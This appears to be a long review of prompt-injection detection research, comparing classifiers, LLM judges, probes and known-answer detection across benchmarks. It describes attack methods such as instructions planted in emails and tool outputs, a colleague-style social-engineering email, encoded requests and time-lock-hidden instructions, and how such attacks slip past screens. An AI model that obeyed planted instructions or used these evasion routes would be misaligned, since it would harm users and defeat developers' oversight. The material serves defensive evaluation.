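The best reply to Lakera is that a screen can't determine whether an instruction belongs in an input without processing its meaning. The email asking someone to send Priya the agenda and an email asking an assistant to forward confidential files both contain requests. A classifier that responds mainly to wording can't reliably tell them apart when the attacker writes like an ordinary colleague.

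Biswas tested instructions that sounded harmless but would change the protected model's task. Prompt Guard 2 gave them scores close to zero, both alone and inside a document. ProtectAI gave them an average score of 0.523 alone but only 0.070 inside a document, which is how indirect injections arrive.

The judge was better than the classifiers at ranking these attacks above harmless documents. On a larger collection of attacks that changed the model's behaviour without any harmful wording, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.42 for ProtectAI, which is worse than guessing. The judge still missed about 80% of these attacks at the threshold Biswas had set using a different kind of text, but a better threshold could catch many of those it missed. Resetting the classifiers' thresholds on the harmless documents themselves, at a 1% false-positive rate, still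 left at least 96% of the attacks undetected. Most of the texts were very short, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary email.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes legitimate instructions. For instance, a writing assistant might call a grammar tool and receive advice to use the active voice. That advice is an instruction, but it helps with the user's task. The benchmark separates such cases from instructions that conflict with the user's task and from text with no instructions.

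Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on the tools' responses, so it rarely mistook legitimate instructions for attacks. But it missed 70% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the subject area. The misses are less surprising given that Meta trained it to look for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

Still, some classifiers can make the distinction, so the reply to Lakera goes too far if it means that none can. Jia and colleagues also tested a text classifier from another research group, trained on examples from their benchmark. On tool responses, it missed at most 17% of attacks in any subject area, with a false-positive rate of 3% or less. Their own detector, AlignSentinel, made almost no errors. It is a small classifier that measures how strongly the tokens in a tool's response attend to those in the user's request, so it can use the meaning of both without prompting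 the model for a judgment.

These scores are probably too high, because GPT-4o wrote the benchmark and the training and test examples come from the same process. On a separate benchmark, the better version of AlignSentinel missed up to 10% of users' attempts to break the developer's rules, though it still caught nearly all the attacks in tool responses. Even so, the results suggest that the main problem with existing classifiers is their training data and the information they receive. A classifier doesn't seem to need to follow instructions to tell a helpful instruction from a hostile one.

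Other attacks would challenge any screen. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that looks like a routine follow-up from a colleague about staffing. It refers to an earlier meeting and claims the user's assistant has permission to process employee data. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research their email about the company's process for new employees.

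OpenAI argues that recognising such an email is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A judge might flag the request as suspicious, but it couldn't verify whether the meeting had happened or anyone had given permission. OpenAI's answer is to limit the damage a deceived agent can do, for example by asking the user before the agent sends information to a third party.

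### Ways to make a judge harder to inject

Developers can keep a judge's understanding of language while trying to limit its tendency to obey the text it is checking.

Limiting the judge to a single output token greatly reduces what an attacker can gain by controlling it, since the judge can't write a misleading explanation or leak its instructions. It also prevents the attacker from hiding a favourable keyword in a longer reply for the software to find. But the attacker needs only one token, the benign verdict, so the main injection attack is still possible. Evasion may even become easier on difficult cases, because the judge can't reason before answering.

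Reading a probability from that token helps a little more. If an injection only partly persuades the judge, the probability of "Yes" may fall without reaching zero, and a low threshold can still catch the attack. This limits injection but doesn't prevent it. Biswas read the judge's score this way, and the added passage still cut the average score by about two-thirds. A lower threshold also catches some attempts at evasion but causes more false alarms.

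A developer can also mark the suspect text as data. *SelfGrader* (2026), a jailbreak detector, puts markers before and after the user's question, then scores it using the model's outputs for the digits 0 to 9. One prompt has the model rate how dangerous the question is, and another how safe it is, with the scale reversed. This looks like a sensible precaution, because an attacker who demanded a particular digit would push the two scores towards opposite conclusions. However, an attacker who got the model to treat the question as harmless could still lower the danger score and raise the safety score.

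Markers reduce the risk of injection by making it clearer to the judge which text to assess and which to obey, but they do nothing about an attack that the judge reads correctly and considers harmless. They may also be unreliable against injection, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh the tags around it. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which delimiters and similar defences had limited effect or made the application work less well.

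The most thorough option is to fine-tune the judge until it no longer follows instructions. Liu and colleagues describe a system called Jatmo, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the protected model for each task. The copies follow no instructions, so they consider the system not vulnerable to prompt injection. Having to fine-tune a new copy for every task is a drawback, but it matters much less for a screen, which has only one task. If the fine-tuning succeeds completely, injection no longer works on the judge, though attackers may still evade detection. The judge is then a large narrow classifier, and the developer can no longer change what it looks for by editing a prompt.

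Such a classifier still needs good training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an older open model, to label texts as clean or contaminated. It wrongly flagged between 10% and 98% of clean examples, depending on their source. They used only 1,000 training texts, all from one collection of news summaries, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained detector could do. Without fine-tuning, the same model was no better when given a simple judge prompt, and flagged at least 89% of clean examples from every source.

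### When the screen is weaker than the model

A screen may also fail because the protected model can understand text that the screen can't. If an attacker writes in a language or code that only the protected model can read, the screen has no basis for giving the text a high score. The models that Prompt Guard 2 protects may be thousands of times its size. A small judge has the same problem to a lesser degree.

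Comparing the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 gives a rough test of whether size matters, though they also have different base encoders. With thresholds set on ordinary prompts, Biswas found that the larger version missed 22% of scams and misinformation planted in documents and the smaller one missed 90%. Part of that gap comes from the thresholds, since the larger version also flagged 15% of harmless documents and the smaller one only 3%. When thresholds were reset to give both the same false-positive rate, the larger version missed 96% of the attacks with harmless wording and the smaller one missed 100%. Extra size seems to help with some attacks, but it didn't make up for training on the wrong signals.

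Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and must let ordinary prompts through. They assume that the possible ordinary prompts are too numerous to list and that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, however many computers work on it. The standard example asks for

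r^(2^T) mod n, where n = p × q.

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and only the puzzle's creator knows the primes p and q. Anyone else has to start with r and square it T times in sequence. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^T to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Suppose p is 3, q is 11, r is 2 and T is 10. A solver must start with 2 and square it ten times, taking the remainder after division by 33 each time, to get 16. The creator finds that 2^10, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 20, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large T, the difference in effort can be enormous.

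Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide an instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. The attacker generates a harmless prompt this way, but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and an instruction that can be decrypted only with the puzzle's solution. These numbers look random to anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt is indistinguishable from a normal one. The protected model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

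They prove that for any such source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a way of generating attacks such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacks from the ordinary prompts. In terms of the attacker's condition, any screen that fast that scores nearly all ordinary prompts below t must also score nearly all these attacks below t. The proof depends only on the filter's running time, so it applies equally to classifiers and judges.

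The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any deployed model has an equivalent weakness. Ball and colleagues build their model specifically to recover and obey hidden instructions, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. No ordinary assistant reconstructs the random numbers behind a user's prompt. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat filters more powerful than the model, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one.

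Ball and colleagues also assume that the filter is weaker than the model, arguing that anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. That makes sense if the worry is that the model itself is malicious. In prompt injection, the developer usually trusts the model but not the email, and could reasonably run a second copy of the model as a judge. The copy would match the model's capacity, but it would take more compute, follow instructions, and might fail on the same inputs. A classifier or probe built on the protected model's internal states could avoid part of that trade-off, because it can use the model's own representation of the input and output only a score.

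In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) also ran small experiments on real filters. They encoded harmful requests in forms that a capable model could decode. One filter passed 34% of the plain requests and at least 66% under every encoding they tried. This supports the general point about capacity, but the filters screened for harmful content, not prompt injection, and the percentages cover only the first part of the attacker's condition. Encoded text also tends to look unusual, unlike the prompts in the theorem, so a screen that can't decode it can still flag it.

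### Using obedience as the alarm

Known-answer detection takes the weakness that Lakera criticises in judges and uses it to detect attacks. The screen gives a language model a secret key, such as a random string of seven letters, and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text. If the model's reply doesn't contain the key, the text has probably distracted it from its instructions, and the screen flags the text:

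flag x if k is not in g(d + x),

where k is the key, g is the detection model and d is the instruction to repeat the key. An injection that takes over the detection model therefore sets off the alarm. To get through, an attack has to leave the detection model on its task and still redirect the protected model.

In 2023, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* found that known-answer detection was the most effective of the existing detection methods it compared. The method still missed attacks that failed to distract the detection model. Liu and colleagues' system, DataSentinel, tries to fix this by making the detection model easier to distract. Fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the key after clean text and to fail to repeat it after text containing an injection. To find those injections, the training program searches for ones that satisfy both parts of the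 attacker's condition.

On existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% and flagged at most 1% of clean texts from any source. Without the fine-tuning, known-answer detection missed up to 21% of one strong type of attack and flagged up to 10% of clean texts. DataSentinel also missed at most 6% of attacks designed to defeat it, except when the protected model's task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker wanted it to perform that same task but give a different answer. In that case, DataSentinel missed 87%. The attacker didn't need to change the model's task, so there was little instruction for the detection model to follow, and the attack became a form of evasion.

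*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that fine-tuning and adversarial training cannot easily remove.

The method can also mistake legitimate instructions for attacks. On Jia and colleagues' benchmark, DataSentinel flagged almost half the harmless tool responses in two of the eight subject areas, entertainment and language, but 6% or fewer in the other six. A model trained to be easily distracted may respond to a grammar tool's advice much as it does to an attacker's command, because the missing key shows only that the text diverted the model, not whether the user would have objected.

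## Experiments on fixed collections of prompts

Most comparisons test screens on a fixed collection of labelled attacks and harmless prompts. These tests need few resources to run and are easy to repeat. They measure a screen's average detection rate on known attacks, but not its resistance to an attacker who adapts. They can also overstate performance on ordinary attacks if the screen was trained on texts much like those in the test.

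### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how large that overstatement can be. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% malicious. The malicious texts included jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a password and plain requests for harmful information. The main detector was an activation probe that used logistic regression to score the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

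Researchers usually pool their datasets, train on most of the texts and test on the rest. Fomin did this five times with a probe, holding back a different fifth of the texts each time, and got an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. These AUROCs mean that, when a harmless text was paired with an attack, the probe scored the harmless text higher in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the first test and 88 of every 1,000 in the second.

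The emails in the collection show how this can happen. Most of the harmless ones came from the archive of the energy company Enron, while many of the attacks came from a public contest and had the words "Subject" and "Body" in front of their text. A classifier could do very well in the usual test by passing anything that resembled Enron's mail and flagging anything in the contest's layout, without learning what an attack is. Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, and 11 of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the source of a text was often enough to label it correctly.

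Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison.

| Dataset | Accuracy when the probe trained on other texts from it | Accuracy when Fomin left it out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
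| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Every Enron email is harmless, so the drop in accuracy on that dataset means the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

A second classifier could name the dataset a text came from 89% of the time, using the same internal states as the probe. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. It is harder to prove that the probe relied on this information. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into more interpretable features, and trained a classifier on those features. For each feature, Fomin then calculated

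retention = the lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets).

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less, so at least half their weight depended on a single dataset. Yet removing all 14 hardly changed the classifier's performance, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop.

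Part of the drop may come from how the pooled AUROC is calculated. It ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes against one another, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Mismatched scales would make the pooled AUROC understate how well the probes rank prompts within each dataset. They would still be a problem for a developer, who has to choose a threshold before knowing what the attacks will look like.

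Fomin tried seven standard fixes, and none closed the gap. One fix deleted the 16 directions in the internal states that best identified the source dataset. Detection rose by 21 percentage points on the contest emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool results. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

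The AUROC also fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points for probes on three other models. Results on individual datasets were erratic. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Several screens on the same indirect injections

Fomin also compared the probe with other screens. One was a judge, Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to label each text as safe or unsafe. Another was Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. The indirect injections in this comparison came from the email contest and from BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, code and tables. Fomin tested the probe on each dataset without training it on that dataset.

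| Screen | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Activation probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Activation probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught five times as many attacks as the judge, with about a tenth of the false alarms. The probe had higher recall than Prompt Guard 2 but raised many more false alarms. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5% of the indirect injections. Fomin lists among the paper's contributions that the probe outperforms Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, but this result shows the opposite.

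The probe's lead over the judge is much more secure. At the judge's false-positive rate of 4.4%, the probe caught 64.9% of attacks. Fomin did not report how Prompt Guard 2 performs with its threshold lowered to give a similar rate, so it isn't clear which of the two is better for a developer who can accept more false alarms. The probe's 6.8% false-positive rate is an average over several kinds of harmless text. Its rate on Enron's emails was 17.4%, which is more relevant to someone screening email.

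Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's classifier both caught 100% of the attempts to extract a password, but every one of those prompts began with the same developer's message, which told the model never to reveal the password, whatever anyone said. Fomin gave the classifiers the whole conversation as one text, so they may have been flagging the developer's warning rather than the attacker's request. Fomin could easily have checked this by attaching the same warning to harmless questions.

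### The wording of the judge's prompt

The judge's 7.1% is probably due largely to its prompt, which was about safety. A planted instruction to email someone the user's search history is a problem because the user didn't ask for it, and the prompt doesn't direct the judge to consider that. The instruction isn't dangerous in the way that instructions for making a weapon are. The same judge caught 85.8% of plain requests for harmful information.

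Fomin tested four versions of the prompt on 10,054 texts, made up of indirect injections and harmless prompts.

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Recall rose more than eightfold between the first version and the last, with no change to the model. But the last version was unusable because it flagged 41% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 91% of the harmless emails in another.

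Most of the changes increased both detections and false alarms, much as lowering a threshold would. Naming indirect injection, however, more than doubled recall while reducing false alarms, so the judge became better at telling attacks from harmless inputs. This supports the earlier suspicion that developers should specify the kinds of attack they want a judge to find.

On these texts the probe caught 68.2% at a false-positive rate of 3.4%, well ahead of the judge given three examples. Fomin adds that a judge can't be given a smoothly adjustable threshold, which was true of this judge, which wrote out its verdict, but not of the judges that Liu and Biswas tested. Fomin also tried asking the judge to reason before answering, but dropped this version because its replies ran out of space before reaching a verdict. That problem came from the set-up, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

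### A test with Singapore's public-service chatbots

Judges did far better in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), a study by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The study used 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless messages to public-service chatbots, including forceful instructions that could easily look like attacks. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o wrote, tried on a chatbot and revised based on the response. This process adapted the attacks to the chatbots but not to the screens, so the test was still a fixed one.

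The judge's prompt is much more elaborate than Fomin's. It tells the model to disregard any fictional or academic framing, identify the underlying request, and place it in one of several categories, such as a workflow instruction or an attempt to bypass safety rules. The model then gives a draft verdict, argues against it, and gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Software converts the result to a score from 0 ("safe" with high confidence) to 1 ("attack" with high confidence). The developer can adjust the threshold for this score, although only six scores are possible.

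Le and colleagues compare the screens by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-5.1, for example, flagged 128 prompts, and 125 of them were attacks. Its precision was 97.7% (125/128), its recall was 78.6% (125/159), and its F1 was 0.871. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

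| Screen | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | narrow classifier | 16% | 4.8% | 0.226 |
| ProtectAI | narrow classifier | 40% | 17.3% | 0.355 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | specialised safety model | 54% | 9.6% | 0.539 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | specialised safety model | 74% | 1.9% | 0.804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | judge | 87% | 3.9% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | judge | 92% | 4.8% | 0.854 |
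| Claude Haiku 4.5 | judge | 89% | 3.6% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5.1 | judge | 79% | 0.4% | 0.871 |

Prompt Guard, a classifier, and Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, each raised 37 false alarms, so their recall can be compared directly. Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 attacks, while Prompt Guard caught 25. No choice of threshold is likely to close that gap. GovTech now uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to screen prompts to public-service chatbots, partly because it takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 seconds for GPT-5.1.

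Another result in the study is hard to believe. The published figures for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. Reversing all its verdicts would make it quite a good screen, with a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. A mix-up in the labels or settings seems more likely than a commercial product performing this badly, so the study's claim that judges surpass Bedrock shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats the test.

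The comparison is also less fair to the narrow classifiers than it looks. The attacks include requests for harmful information disguised as fiction or research, and the judge's prompt classes a request to explain how phishing works as an attack unless the user shows a defensive purpose. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect attempts to override instructions, so it would not be expected to flag such a request. The same team wrote the judge's prompt and selected the test prompts, and the judge's prompt has a category for the kind of forceful workflow instructions that the team included as traps. The off-the-shelf classifiers had no comparable preparation. These problems don't invalidate the judges' results, but they make the study better evidence of what a well-prepared judge can do than of how much worse classifiers are at detecting prompt injection.

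On every model tested, Le and colleagues' prompt also outperformed the one in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks more directly for a verdict and a confidence score. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case, possibly because the prompt already makes the judge reason in writing.

### More than one judge

If different judges make different mistakes, combining them might help. Le and colleagues tested this by taking a weighted average of the judges' scores,

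mixture score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. If one judge has a weight of 0.6 and gives a score of 1, and another has a weight of 0.4 and gives a score of 0.4, the mixture score is 0.76. They chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, in rotation.

The gains from combining models were small. GPT-5.1 alone had an F1 of 0.880 in this test. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901, the best result. The test included only 159 attacks, so the whole improvement comes to roughly half a dozen verdicts. Some of it is probably luck, since this group was the best of 25 combinations. Six of the ten pairs did worse than their better member alone, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three within it.

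In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a prompt was an injection and another argue that it was harmless, before a third gave the verdict. They compared this with a single judge, using three small open models. The table shows how many attacks from the email contest each arrangement caught, and how often it flagged harmless texts containing trigger words, taken from Li and Liu's NotInject collection.

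| Model | Attacks caught: single judge → CourtGuard | False-positive rate: single judge → CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% → 74% | 42% → 26% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% → 15% | 9% → 5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% → 26% | 1% → 1% |

Wu and Maslowski suggest that the debate makes the final judge consider the harmless interpretation, whereas a single judge often seems to assume a verdict before giving its reasons. That could be right, but with Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard flagged fewer attacks and fewer harmless texts. A single judge with a higher threshold would do the same without two extra model calls. Showing that debate improves the verdicts would require comparing the two arrangements at the same false-positive rate. The Phi results come closest to this comparison, and there the debate did help, though CourtGuard still missed three-quarters of the attacks.

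On the Qualifire benchmark, a mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the single judge was more accurate than CourtGuard with all three models. Wu and Maslowski give CourtGuard's recall there with Gemma as 65% in one place and 83% in another. Both figures are below the single judge's, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The choice of model mattered more than the debate. With the same instructions, a single judge caught 96% of the email attacks when it ran on Gemma and 17% when it ran on Phi. The researchers had refined those instructions on Gemma, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage.

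### Why the winner changes from study to study

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) shows that the ranking of detectors can easily change even when no judge is involved. Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts and tested them on four collections. The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words. Others use sentence embeddings or fine-tuned encoders, sometimes combined with hand-written rules that look for signs such as a fake developer's message. They also included ProtectAI's classifier without further training.

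They ranked the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign texts. The table lists the top-ranked detector on each collection and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Test collection | Highest macro-F1 | Winner's recall | ProtectAI's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa encoder with rules | 96% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa encoder | 52% | 21% |
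| Injections and harmless texts with trigger words | word counts | 54% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire | sentence embeddings with rules | 24% | 33% |

A different detector performed best on each collection. On the third, a detector that counts words beat every neural network, which Akinrele and Gowda attribute to distinctive phrases in that collection's attacks. ProtectAI's classifier was almost useless there, as its difficulty with trigger words would suggest, yet on Qualifire it had higher recall than the winner. An honest study could easily have ranked ProtectAI's classifier first or last.

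The ranking also depended on the measure. On the second collection, RoBERTa with rules had a slightly lower macro-F1 than DeBERTa but caught more attacks at a 5% false-positive rate (59% versus 52%). Some of these differences could also be due to chance. On the third collection, DeBERTa's recall at the same false-positive rate averaged 60% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

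Fomin's results and GovTech's conflict less than they seem to, because Fomin's data show both patterns. Fomin's judge caught more harmful requests than Prompt Guard 2 (86% vs. 37%) and more jailbreaks (60% vs. 49%), though it raised more false alarms. It did worse on indirect injections. GovTech's attacks came from a simulated user trying to talk a chatbot into something, and most were of the kinds on which Fomin's judge did better.

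The judges were also very different. Fomin used an 8-billion-parameter model with a short prompt, while GovTech used much stronger commercial models with a detailed one. Nobody has yet varied the model, the prompt and the type of attack separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference in results. Based on Fomin's wording test, I would guess that the prompt accounts for a good deal of it.

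Reported scores may also depend on who built the benchmark. Wu and Maslowski cite a score of 97.6% for Sentinel, a small classifier from Qualifire, on Qualifire's own benchmark. Fomin's probe was 95.8% accurate on Qualifire's data after training on part of it, and 77.8% accurate without that training. Sentinel may be an excellent detector, but a test on unrelated data would be more convincing. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating such models.

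The newest judges in these studies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, and no comparable test appears to have used one of the strongest models of 2026. Newer judges would probably recognise more attacks, since the stronger models generally did better in GovTech's test. They would also cost more to run on every message, and it is unclear whether they would be harder to inject.

### Jev and other decision models

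Since September 2026, developers have had another option between a classifier and a judge. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the founder of TypeSafe AI, announced a model that makes decisions for software and can't write text. A developer sends Jev a "state" (the information to consider) and questions that have a fixed type of answer, and Jev returns answers with probabilities (TypeSafe AI, *Introduction*). To screen inputs, a developer could send an email as the state and ask whether it contains instructions to an AI system.

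Almeida says that Jev matches existing language models on quick decisions of this sort, is about a hundred times faster, and can't hallucinate. The last claim is true only in the sense that a model restricted to a list of answers can't make up one that isn't on the list. It can still pick the wrong answer. The design doesn't rule out injection either. Jev has a classifier's output, but the developer defines its task in words, as with a judge, and Jev receives those words together with the attacker's text. Only testing could establish whether that text can change how Jev interprets the question.

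Several companies have released similar products. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, mentions Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. Like Prompt Guard, these models give no reasons, so a person reviewing a flagged email would have only a probability to go on.

Red Hat, the software company, has benchmarked Jev against its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency (Cyril, 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*). The comparison is for engineers who want the flexibility of a judge without giving up reliability. A screen that scores well on safety in general may not detect planted instructions well.

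Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave a decision model at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Fomin's best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 for a single type of detector, so a comparison that leaves every model at 0.50 may mostly measure where each model's scores fall.

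## Experiments on the text that agents' tools return

An agent's input screen mostly processes software output, such as calendar entries, transaction lists, product records and one-line confirmations. Little of this resembles the prompts in most public collections, so a classifier that handles prompts well may do badly on it. Liu tested fifteen detectors and two judges on such text, and their ranking changed considerably.

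### Replaying an agent's tool calls without the agent

The main test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each of its 97 user tasks comes with the correct sequence of tool calls. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs exactly as an agent would receive them. Nobody had planted attacks in the simulated accounts, so every output was harmless and needed no labelling.

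Liu put one of AgentDojo's ready-made injections in every place where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. If an output differed from its counterpart in the clean run, Liu labelled it as injected. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack's text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack and labelled those outputs benign. A detector's correct flags on them would have counted as false alarms. With the comparison method, three kinds of attack gave 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones.

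Liu repeated the exercise on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 clean outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

The third test set, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, without simulating an agent. Liu used 1,200 clean texts and 2,435 injected ones. All the attacks in the study were fixed in advance, and Liu treats the recall figures as upper bounds because an adaptive attacker would lower them.

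### A leader on one benchmark and near the bottom on another

The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate on each test set. Horizon-Labs is a 308-million-parameter classifier released in 2026 and named after its developer. The judges are small open models, each given the user's request and the tool's output.

| Screen | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
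| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Liu set each threshold on the same benign texts used in the test. This makes every screen look slightly better than it would in use, where a developer has to choose the threshold in advance. On AgentDojo, 1% of the benign outputs is only about six, so a few unusual outputs can move a threshold a lot. This happened to the Llama judge, whose 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%. The Qwen judge's interval is narrower, from 53% to 63%.

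PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Rankings also changed between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Prismor, the small language model fine-tuned as a detector, fell from 72% to 15%, while Sheltron rose from 20% to 95%. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A value of 0.28 means that about 64% of detector pairs came in the same order on both benchmarks, compared with 50% by chance. With only fifteen detectors, that isn't statistically distinguishable from no agreement.

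Despite its 2.1%, PIGuard caught 73% of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. It often scored harmless outputs as high as attacks, so a threshold high enough to pass the harmless ones also passed nearly all the attacks. Liu cut long outputs off at PIGuard's limit of 512 tokens, so some attacks may never have reached it, but this could explain at most the 27% that it missed at the default threshold.

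### What PIGuard's training data contained

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for material from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and programming answers), some with planted attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half, which is the only half Liu used for the main results.

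PIGuard's developers did nothing improper, and PIGuard had not simply memorised the attacks. Its recall was 97.9% on both halves of the benchmark together and 95.1% on the test half alone. But the same people wrote both halves, and the attacks sit in the same kinds of email and table. Some of the clean texts, including 31% of the emails, were identical across the two halves. The 95.1% is a fair measure of how PIGuard performs on similar material.

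PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output.

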